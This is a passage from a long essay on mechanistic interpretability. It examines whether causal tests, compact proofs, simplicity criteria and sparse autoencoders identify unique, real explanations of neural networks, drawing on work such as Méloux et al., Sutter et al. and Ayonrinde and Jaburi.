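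Probes are still useful for deciding where to intervene. If a probe finds a direction in the activations that tracks sentiment, researchers can replace a positive review's value along that direction with a negative review's. If the model then continues the positive review as though it were negative, that value is a cause of what it writes. The researchers would still have to find out how the earlier layers compute the sentiment and how the later layers turn it into words.

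## Does passing causal tests show that an explanation is the right one?

Unlike a probe, an intervention can show that a network uses an internal value. Researchers usually also want to say that their explanation describes how the network works, but several incompatible explanations of one network can pass the same intervention tests.

### Faithfulness and the "ur-explanation"

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to match the network's activations at each layer (explanatory faithfulness), not just its outputs (behavioural faithfulness). Explanatory faithfulness comes in degrees and applies to a stated range of inputs. The rule "add the two numbers and keep the remainder" is behaviourally faithful to every network that has learned modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' explanation in terms of waves and trigonometric identities also describes the steps between input and output, and Ayonrinde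 and Jaburi cite it as an example of explanatory faithfulness.

They define explanatory faithfulness by reference to an "ur-explanation" (from the German prefix for "original"), the ideal account of a network's behaviour on a range of inputs in terms of the internal structure it learned. This account need not be elegant. If a network has memorised some answers and relies on rough rules of thumb for others, its ur-explanation will include both. The ur-explanation gives researchers a fact to be right or wrong about, so they can distinguish a real explanation from a "just-so story" that happens to fit the outputs.

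Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the ur-explanation is unique, but they give little support for this. Their appendix argues that successful networks must contain such explanations, then lists uniqueness among the conclusions without arguing for it separately. The claim also fits badly with their view, stated elsewhere in the paper, that the best explanation depends on what the reader already understands and wants to do. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". The two positions might be reconciled if the various good explanations were all summaries of a single ur-explanation, but even an ideal account leaves out some of the network's arithmetic, and someone has to decide what to omit.

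The layer-by-layer comparison is also a problem because the boundaries between layers may not be the boundaries between steps. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), including Ayonrinde, adopt the definition of explanatory faithfulness in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, but they point out that a network can spread one operation over several layers or fit several operations into one. The definition also does not favour short explanations, since a complete list of the network's arithmetic matches every activation exactly.

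### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria pick out one explanation. The researchers trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer could search its possible explanations extensively. Each explanation consisted of an algorithm built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, and the location of each gate in the network.

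In one search, which started from circuits, Méloux and colleagues deleted every possible combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

The other search started from two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates in different ways. It looked for places in the network where interchange interventions, which swap in values from another input, always had the effect that one of the algorithms predicted. It found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

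A simpler network illustrates how one set of activations can have two readings. Suppose it has two hidden units:

unit 1 = *a* + *b*

unit 2 = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 0.5)

output = 3 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2

| Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

XOR is true when OR is true and AND is not. Unit 1 computes OR if any value above zero counts as "true", and AND if only the value 2 does. Unit 2 can be read in the same two ways. So one reading has OR in unit 1 and AND in unit 2, another swaps them, and both agree with the network on every input.

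An interchange intervention can distinguish the two readings. We run the network on one 0 and one 1, but set unit 1 to 0, its value when both inputs are 0. The answer should change from 1 to 0 if unit 1 is OR, but stay the same if it is AND, because AND is false for both input pairs. The output is 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which counts as 0, so the OR reading is correct.

The 45,543 readings are therefore weaker evidence against causal tests than their number suggests, because Méloux and colleagues checked that they were consistent with the activations but did not test them with swaps. Limiting explanations to logic gates also excluded some good ones. For example, unit 1 above is best described as counting the 1s among the inputs, which predicts its values of 0, 1 and 2 exactly. This description would do better on explanatory faithfulness than either OR or AND.

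The 159 matches are more troubling, since all of them passed every swap. Some may not actually conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but a network that carries a value unchanged through two layers has it in both. The finding that two different algorithms passed is harder to dismiss.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation in the algorithm search, and none did in the circuit search. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten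 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These networks are very small, and nobody can search a language model in this way. The results show that a researcher could satisfy the usual criteria without having found a unique ur-explanation, but they don't refute the claim that each network has one.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Testing an algorithm against a network requires a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Researchers usually allow only simple mappings, such as single units or a rotation of the activations, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when any reversible mapping is allowed. They proved that every algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of every network that solves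 the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, this is because a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from a layer's activations, as long as those activations still identify the input. When a researcher swaps that value, the mapping can produce new activations that make the later layers give whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Constructing the mapping requires complete knowledge of the network, and Sutter and colleagues describe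 it as an extreme form of overfitting, or fitting the particular examples instead of a general pattern.

They acknowledge that the second and third assumptions can fail. But they prove that untrained transformers with unlimited numerical precision almost certainly satisfy the second, and they cite evidence that both are close to true in practice.

The proof shows only that suitable mappings exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find them by training. They began with a small network trained on the same task as the XNOR circuit, which compares two pairs of items. With linear mappings, which rotate the activations, the algorithm that compares each pair separately fitted the early layers much better than the third. With ten-layer networks as mappings, it fitted all the layers almost perfectly. The difference between layers therefore depended on the choice of mapping, though a researcher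 who used only linear ones could have concluded that the comparisons happen early in the network. The most powerful mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

The same thing happened with language models. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the earlier example about Mary and John, which a model should complete with the name of the person receiving something. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. They tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Non-linear mappings matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. These models had random weights and could not do the task, so the mapping must have supplied the method. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the network solves the task.

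Experiments do not always achieve the theorem's result. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm for the pairs task that just copies the first item and then works out the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of mapping. They suspect their mapping networks were too small.

### One system, two sets of variables

A complicated mapping can also hide differences in how two systems work. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues give an example based on the XNOR circuit, in which *B*₁ and *B*₂ record whether the first and second pairs match, and *C* records whether *B*₁ equals *B*₂.

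Their alternative circuit has the same inputs and output but different intermediate variables. *D*₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, like *B*₁. *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and *C* copies *D*₂. No variable holds the result for the second pair, and *D*₁ has no effect on the answer.

Nevertheless, a reversible translation links the two circuits, with *B*₁ = *D*₁ and *B*₂ = XNOR(*D*₁, *D*₂). For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the alternative circuit has *D*₁ = 1 and *D*₂ = 0, which translate to *B*₁ = 1 and *B*₂ = 0. These values are correct because only the first pair matches.

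Interventions on the original circuit can also be translated into interventions on the alternative circuit, but the translation is not simple. In the original circuit, a researcher can set *B*₁ to 1 and leave everything else alone. To get the same effect in the alternative circuit, the researcher has to set *D*₁ to 1 and also replace the rule for *D*₂ with one that compares only the second pair. With operations like this, the alternative circuit passes every causal test for the original algorithm. Yet it seems wrong to say that the alternative circuit compares the two pairs separately, since the researcher had to rewrite it to make it do so.

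Geiger and colleagues accept that the alternative circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation allows full control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. But they do not think every true claim of this kind explains much.

### Interventions that activate an unused part

Even a simple linear swap can mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and other researchers warned that an intervention may activate a "dormant pathway", a route through the network that ordinary inputs do not use. Méloux and colleagues discuss the dispute that followed.

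An example with two units shows how. Unit 1 is +1 for a positive film review and −1 for a negative one, but the later layers don't use it. Unit 2 is 0 for every review, although the later layers would respond if it changed. The network judges reviews without using either unit.

Now suppose a researcher swaps values along the diagonal between the two units, which changes their sum but not their difference. A negative review has activations of −1 and 0, which sum to −1, and a positive one has activations of 1 and 0, which sum to 1. To give the negative review the positive review's sum, the swap adds 1 to each unit, making the activations 0 and 1. Unit 2 is now active for the first time, the later layers respond to it, and the network may call the review positive.

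The diagonal combines a unit that has the information but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but lacks the information. The successful swap only makes the diagonal appear to carry the network's judgement. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found by such methods still let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think this settles the dispute once researchers say what they want the explanation for. That seems right for someone who wants to steer a model, but not for someone who wants to know how it judges reviews when nobody is intervening.

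### The dispute over group operations

Researchers have also reached different conclusions about the same kind of trained network, one that learns group operations, which generalise modular addition. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) defines a group as a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. One element, the identity, changes nothing, every element has an inverse that undoes it, and a chain of combinations gives the same result however it is bracketed. The whole numbers with addition are a group only if they include the negative numbers, because otherwise 3 would have no inverse.

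The main example is S₅, the group of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks combine the elements of a group using matrices. Mathematicians can represent each element as a matrix so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On this account, the network turns its inputs into matrices, multiplies them and picks the answer whose matrix best fits the product. This extends the wave mechanism for modular addition, since a rotation of a circle can be written as a matrix. The account explained 95–98% of the variation in the scores for networks trained on addition modulo 113, but only 59% for one network trained on S₅.

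Stander and colleagues studied the same task and the same kind of network but concluded that the network sorts rearrangements into equal-sized batches called cosets. For example, sorting the 120 rearrangements by where they put the fifth object gives five batches of 24. A network can use its inputs' batches to narrow down which batch contains the answer, and combining many different sortings leaves one answer. Their causal interventions supported this account but did not settle which account was right.

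Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both accounts were incomplete. (Jaburi is also a co-author of the definition of mechanistic interpretability.) They found that the matrices in these networks move a small set of points among themselves, as a rotation can move the corners of a triangle. For S₅, these are five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space. The network's score for a candidate answer *z*, given the inputs *x* and *y*, is approximately a sum of terms of the form

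score = −Σ (*b* · *ρ*(*g*)*b′*) × ReLU(*a* · (*b* − *b′*))

Here *b* and *b′* run over all pairs of points, *a* is a fixed direction, and *g* is the rearrangement left over after undoing *x* and *y* from *z*. The matrix *ρ*(*g*) moves the points as *g* does. If *z* is the right answer, *g* leaves every point where it is.

For evenly spaced points, the formula has a simple meaning. Measure each point's height along the direction *a*. The score is a constant minus a multiple of the total distance by which *g* moves points upwards. With three points at heights 1, 0 and −1, it works out as 2 − 1.5 × the upward movement:

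| What is left over from the candidate answer | Upward movement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the right answer) | 0 | 2 |
| A swap of two neighbouring heights | 1 | 0.5 |
| A swap of the top and bottom points | 2 | −1 |
| Moving all three points round in a cycle | 2 | −1 |

Any rearrangement that moves points at different heights must move at least one of them up, so the right answer always scores highest. Both earlier accounts had found part of this structure. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found the matrices but not the points they move. The cosets also fit, because all the rearrangements that take a given point to a given place form a coset.

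### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare the three accounts by a standard that did not depend on anyone's judgement. Jason Gross and other researchers had introduced the method earlier in 2024. It is based on the idea that someone who really understands a network should be able to guarantee how well it performs without trying every input.

The method uses a program called a verifier, which takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so the verifier may use the explanation as a guide but must check everything the bound depends on. A bad explanation therefore weakens the bound without making it false.

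A trivial verifier could always return a guaranteed accuracy of 0%, which takes almost no computation and is true of any network but is useless. Another could run the network on every possible input and return the exact accuracy, which requires no understanding of the network but a lot of computation. For S₅ there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of inputs, and for a language model there are far too many inputs to try. A good explanation should give a guarantee close to the true accuracy with much less computation than trying every input.

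For the group networks, the verifier works in three steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. It calculates by how much the right answer beats the best wrong answer in the idealised version.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.

The real network must also give the right answer if its deviations could not erase that answer's lead. In the example with three points, the lead is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so deviations that could reduce it by at most 1 would leave the right answer guaranteed. If they could reduce it by 1.8, the network may still be right, but there is no guarantee.

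The explanation saves time because the idealised score depends only on *g*, the rearrangement left over. The lead is therefore the same for every pair of inputs, so the verifier doesn't have to calculate it 14,400 times. A record of the verifier's run is a mathematical proof of the guarantee. A faster run gives a shorter proof, which is why the proofs are called compact.

Wu and colleagues used their own explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on S₅, three times faster than by trying every input. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation includes something important that the earlier ones missed.

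It is weaker evidence that the account is complete. More than half of the networks did not reach the 95% guarantee. They may work differently, or follow the account too noisily for the verifier to confirm it. A compact proof also concerns accuracy, which measures only outputs. Two different explanations could both lead to short proofs of the same guarantee, so the method can rank explanations without showing that the best one so far is the only one.

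### Restricting the mappings

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple mappings, and some evidence supports using linear ones. As the 410-million-weight Pythia model learned to complete the sentences about names, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's performance, whereas an eight-layer mapping was almost perfect from the start. Geiger and colleagues also know of no variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly.

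But small networks can use non-linear codes. Geiger and colleagues cite research by Róbert Csordás and others on networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a size, so that successive symbols were nested like the layers of an onion. A researcher who allowed only linear mappings could miss such a variable. And if researchers assume that networks store variables linearly, their results can't fairly test that assumption. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to trust the linear results but admit that they can't formally justify this. Even the linear mappings sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, which suggests that these mappings too had learned part of the task.

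Philosophers faced a similar problem long before language models existed. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system implements almost any program if the standard for implementation is loose enough. David Chalmers and others replied that, to implement a program, a system must have parts whose causal relations mirror those in the program. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough without limits on how the system can be divided into parts. Geiger and colleagues think any such limit must come from something other than the interventionist idea of a cause, because even the most contrived translations provide control over the system.

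Limiting the mappings would also not change the results of Méloux and colleagues, who found 159 matches even though they matched variables directly to groups of units, without any rotation. They suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction that accounts for every state of the network and gives a reason for leaving out any component.

### Testing on new inputs

A mapping that has only fitted its training examples should fail on different ones. A mapping that had looked nearly perfect had low accuracy when Sutter and colleagues trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another.

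Geiger and colleagues make such predictions central to good explanation. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the XNOR algorithm, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows after learning to tell up from down. They cite evidence that the same reasoning works for language models. Jing Huang and other researchers found that locating an algorithm's variables inside a model helped them predict its answers on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model had to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version gave prices in Turkish lira. The model tended to answer correctly when it had matched the new question to the algorithm it already used.

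How much a test on new inputs proves depends on how different those inputs are. Many of Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mappings worked on new examples of the same kind, including mappings for untrained models. XOR has only four possible inputs apart from noise, which leaves hardly anything new to test. Two explanations may also make the same predictions on every new input that anyone tries.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

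If several explanations pass, one could choose the shortest. Gauderis and colleagues make this precise with the minimum description length principle, which measures explanations in bits. For a network's behaviour *B* and an explanation *E*,

total length = length of *E* + length of the corrections needed to get from *E* to *B*

Because researchers know the network exactly, Gauderis and colleagues treat an explanation's error and length separately. They set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it. The limit applies to every component the explanation covers as well as to the final output, so an explanation cannot pass just by giving the right answers.

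They then divide the length of an explanation into two parts. The first describes the network's parts and connections, and the second relates those parts to ideas that a person understands. A new way of dividing up the network is an improvement only if it shortens the first by more than it lengthens the second. For example, it is worse if it removes 40 bits from the first but adds 60 to the second. This counts against the contrived mappings in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, because a ten-layer mapping needs a long explanation.

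However, the number of words needed to relate parts to human ideas depends on the person. A mathematician who knows group theory needs fewer for the S₅ mechanism than someone who does not, so the shortest explanation may differ between them. The researcher also has to choose the limit on the error, and the preferred explanation may change with that limit. Méloux and colleagues add that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different account because it uses one more unit.

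### Accepting several explanations

The remaining option is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Different explanations of a network can also coexist if they answer different questions or leave out different details. However, Méloux and colleagues kept both the question and the choice of details to leave out fixed in their experiments, and still found many explanations.

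This is reasonable when two explanations describe the same causal structure in different variables, as happens when a researcher rotates the axes of the activations, but less so when they disagree about what the parts do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to name things that really exist in the network, so they could not accept two accounts that contradict each other about what exists there. The choice is also not always just a matter of convenience. To disable OR and leave AND working in the small XOR network, someone would have to change unit 1 according to one reading and unit 2 according to the other, and only one of these changes would work.

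## When do the parts named in an explanation really exist in the model?

If two explanations of a network disagree about which unit computes OR and which computes AND, at least one of them names a part that the network does not have. The ontic requirement in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition excludes any explanation that does this. The requirement is hard to apply because a network's only labelled parts are its weights, units and layers, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that there may be no clear test for whether a feature is real.

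### Two meanings of "ontic"

Philosophers were already using "ontic" in another sense. Wesley Salmon held in 1984 that explanations exist in the world. On his view, an event is explained by its place in a network of causes, whether or not anyone has described them. Carl Craver defended a similar view in 2014 by comparing four things that can be said to explain the nerve impulse: Jon, Jon's book, Jon's mental model, and the flow of sodium and potassium ions. The first three are a person and his representations, but the flow of ions would explain the impulse even if nobody had ever studied a nerve cell. Craver gives priority to this last sense of "explain" because the facts about the ions determine whether Jon's explanation is any good.

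For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, an explanation is a statement that answers a "why" question, and it is ontic if the things it names are real. "The aether pushed the bottle" is an explanation in this sense, although a bad one. In Craver's sense, the things themselves do the explaining, so the statement explains nothing because the aether does not exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi blur this difference when they cite Salmon and write that ontic explanations "consist of real, physical entities", which describes things like ions rather than statements about them. "Physical" also fits badly with their description of neural networks as abstract mathematical objects. Their examples make most sense if an ontic explanation is a statement about parts that the network really has.

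Cory Wright objected in 2012 that the older sense is only a figure of speech, so that "the flow of ions explains the impulse" is short for "someone can explain the impulse by citing the flow of ions". Phyllis Illari argued in 2013 that a good mechanistic explanation has to meet an ontic standard, which is to describe the real mechanism, and an epistemic one, which is to give people something they can understand and use. She held that neither standard is more basic. Craver could accept much of this and still hold that whether a description of a mechanism is correct depends on the facts about the mechanism. Neither objection counts against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view, because they already treat explanations as statements and want people to understand them.

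Alisa Bokulich's objection is more serious for them, because she argues that models can explain through fictions. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen, an electron circles the nucleus in one of several fixed orbits and emits light when it drops to a lower one. Physicists no longer believe in these orbits, yet Balmer's formula for the colours of hydrogen's light follows from the model. Physicists can also use the model to work out what would happen if things were different. For example, it correctly predicts that a single electron around a nucleus with twice the charge would emit light at wavelengths about a quarter as long. Bokulich concludes that the model explains the colours, provided that physicists can also say why the fiction can be trusted in these cases.

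One reply is that Bohr's model succeeds because of what it gets right. Hydrogen does have fixed energy levels, and it emits light when it drops from one to another. The explanation would hold without the orbits. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues' sum of five cosines only approximates the scores of their addition network, but this does not make the waves in the network unreal. The ontic requirement can therefore allow simplification as long as the parts the explanation depends on exist. But physicists could separate the orbits from the energy levels only once they had a better theory, and interpretability researchers seldom have one.

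### Too many candidates

Every weight and activation in a network exists, but so does every combination of them. For example, the third activation plus twice the ninth has a definite value for every input. If having a definite value were enough to make something a real part, the ontic requirement would exclude almost nothing. Similarly, the stars in the constellation Orion exist, but they lie at very different distances and form a group only as seen from Earth.

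A network's design supports some ways of dividing it into parts. Barez and colleagues explain that certain operations give a layer a privileged basis by treating each unit separately, which makes the individual units matter. ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns the pair 1, −1 into 1, 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45°, it becomes 1.41, 0, which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives 1, −1 again, so the result depends on which axes the network uses. The residual stream, the running list of numbers that a transformer's components read from and add to, has no such operation. A researcher could rotate the whole stream, adjust every component that reads or writes it, and get the same outputs, so the design gives no particular reason to treat a single entry in that list as a unit.

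An explanation built on the wrong units can fail completely. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who studies single neurons in a network that stores its information along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. A neuron here is one unit in a network, usually a unit inside an MLP in transformers. Even methods that make few assumptions about meaning require some assumption about where in the network to look.

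### Patterns and what they stand for

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal pattern, such as a direction in the activations, and the content is what the pattern stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues point out that this distinction separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which patterns represent it. Whether the pattern exists is also a separate question from whether its content exists. A language model could have a real internal pattern for unicorns, and an explanation that named this pattern would not be false just because there are no unicorns.

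Jacqueline Harding gives three conditions for a network's activations to represent a property: they carry information about the property, the network uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Othello-GPT, a case study in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), shows how researchers can test these conditions. Kenneth Li and other researchers trained this small transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board.

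- **Information.** A probe can read from the activations whether each square is empty, black or white.
- **Use.** In Othello, a player has to trap at least one opposing disc between two of their own. Suppose a black disc lies between a white disc and an empty square, so that White may play on the empty square. If a researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads the black disc as white, White has nothing to trap there. A network that uses this information should stop predicting the move (unless it traps a disc in another direction). Li and colleagues found that such changes did shift the predictions towards moves that were legal on the altered board.
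- **Misrepresentation.** After the change, the network treats the disc as white although the moves it received imply that it is black, so its activations are wrong about the game.

Some philosophers think the last condition is unnecessary. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. The paper argues that neither explains anything alone. For example, a network might represent the board correctly and still choose a bad move because of a fault elsewhere. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets out criteria for attributing beliefs to a model, also finds the condition redundant for its purposes.

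The condition is still useful in experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi test use by removing information and checking whether the network does worse, but that can also happen because the researcher damaged something else. Patching in false information has to produce the particular mistake the researcher predicted, which is less likely to happen by accident. But the three conditions do not always identify a single vehicle, because if a direction passes all three, a slightly tilted one will probably pass them nearly as well.

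### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main reason for believing that features exist is the no-miracles argument, which they take from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam inferred that the best scientific theories are roughly true, and that the things they name, such as electrons, exist, because the theories are so successful.

They first apply the argument to networks, which, like theories, condense a large amount of data and make predictions about new cases. They argue that it would be a miracle if a network could play Go or write working code while its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. They infer that the network's activations represent real things and that it contains an explanation for researchers to find. In 2024, Darrell Rowbottom and two other philosophers similarly argued that if the no-miracles argument is sound for science, a version of it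 is sound for AI systems too.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the no-miracles argument to researchers' own explanations of networks, and call this second application "NMA²". They argue that if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer very well, and those activations meet Harding's conditions when researchers intervene, it would be a miracle if the explanation did not roughly match what the network does.

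A theory can make correct predictions and still be wrong about what exists. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel proposed a theory of light as waves in an aether. Siméon Denis Poisson noticed that it implied something apparently absurd, a bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. The theory had passed an impressive test, but there is no aether. Many philosophers conclude that such successes support a theory's equations more than its account of what exists. Similarly, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda's matrix account closely predicted the scores of networks that add, but it left out the points that the matrices move.

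The argument also depends on how many wrong explanations would succeed. Suppose 1% of the explanations that researchers propose are right, right ones always pass a test, and wrong ones pass 5% of the time. The probability that an explanation is right, given that it passed, is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.17

An explanation that passes the test is therefore still probably wrong, even though wrong explanations rarely pass. Ignoring this is called the base rate fallacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to a version of the argument by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann that avoids the fallacy by considering how often theories in a field succeed. If half of all proposed explanations passed the same test, about 47% of all those proposed would have to be right, and the probability that a passing explanation was right would rise to 95%.

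But this calculation assumes that wrong explanations rarely pass. That looks doubtful for some tests, because Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that passed every swap they tried on one tiny network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest statistical tests of circuits as a practical version of their argument, but acknowledge in a footnote that researchers' standards for such tests may be much too weak.

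Success can also have a different cause than a researcher assumes. An image classifier might distinguish wolves from dogs by the snow behind the wolves. It would have picked up a real regularity, which would explain its success, but a researcher who labelled the relevant pattern "wolf" would be wrong about its content. A similar doubt applies to interpretability methods. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* reports a finding by Enyan and McCoy that one hypothesis could account for the successes of several existing methods. The hypothesis is that networks store a structured object as a sum of patterns, each combining an item with its role. The methods would then work even if networks were not built from the units that the methods' inventors assumed.

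The no-miracles argument therefore supports the claim that a successful network contains some real structure, and gives some support to an explanation that has passed severe tests. It does not show which units make up that structure, so researchers have looked for direct evidence.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons were the obvious first candidates for the parts of an explanation, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

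The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. For example, two activations can hold three features if their directions are 120° apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero leaves only the active feature. When two features are active at strength 1, each of them reads as 0.5. When all three are, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

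A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It reads a list of activations *x*, computes a strength *f* for each feature in a large dictionary, and rebuilds *x* as a sum of the dictionary's directions *d*:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

In the classic version, training minimises

error in rebuilding *x* + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The second term makes the autoencoder use few features at a time, and *λ* sets how strongly. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

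### Do sparse autoencoders find real features?

If a network uses a certain set of features, repeated searches should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. They concluded that the set of features an autoencoder finds is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

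Patrick Leask and other researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). By adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, they showed that the smaller one had missed information. They also trained another autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary and found that many split into simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If small dictionaries are incomplete and the features in large ones are compounds, neither gives a definitive list of basic parts.

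In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked whether more training data would help. They compared autoencoders trained on up to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. They paired features across the two dictionaries and counted a pair as a strict match only if the two features had similar detecting directions and similar rebuilding directions. The cut-off for similarity was a cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46°. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model.

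| Type of autoencoder | Training tokens | Both directions pair with the same feature | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Even the autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations well enough that putting them back into the model gave predictions close to those with the 500-million-token version. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve a model's behaviour about equally well without containing the same features. This is a problem for any argument that a dictionary's features are real because it preserves the model's behaviour. Loose matches between features can also mislead. One pair with middling similarity consisted of a feature for medical topics such as cancer and a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

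The disagreement between dictionaries may matter less than these figures suggest. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Gleb Gerasimov and others, who found that features that change from run to run contribute little to rebuilding the activations. These features also fall within groups of directions that do recur. Different runs may therefore find the same small region of the activations but divide it along different axes.

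### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a unique set of basic features. They assume that each of a model's representations is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed dictionary, that the features can be recovered from the sum, and that the features occur in rich enough combinations. From these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can produce the same representations with fewer features per input, and that any smaller dictionary must use at least 2*K* features for some inputs.

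They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for both. The word saves effort until the person wants to describe a tree on its own and has to say something like "pavement-tree without pavement". Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" take less effort overall.

The theory predicts that small autoencoders find the most common atomic features and that larger ones add rarer features without losing the common ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared dictionaries, the sets of features that autoencoders learn. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000 features. Pairs of dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. With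 a standard statistical method for finding directions, the overlap was usually 0% and never more than 15%.

They also addressed feature splitting, in which several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace one broad feature from a smaller dictionary. The theory predicts that the broad feature should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold it along with the narrow ones, and in some cases they found that it did.

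These results are consistent with those of Paulo and Belrose if common features are stable and rare ones are not, because a dictionary of 131,000 features contains many rare ones. But the uniqueness proof applies only if the representations have this form. Also, the experiments used embedding models, and models that generate text may differ.

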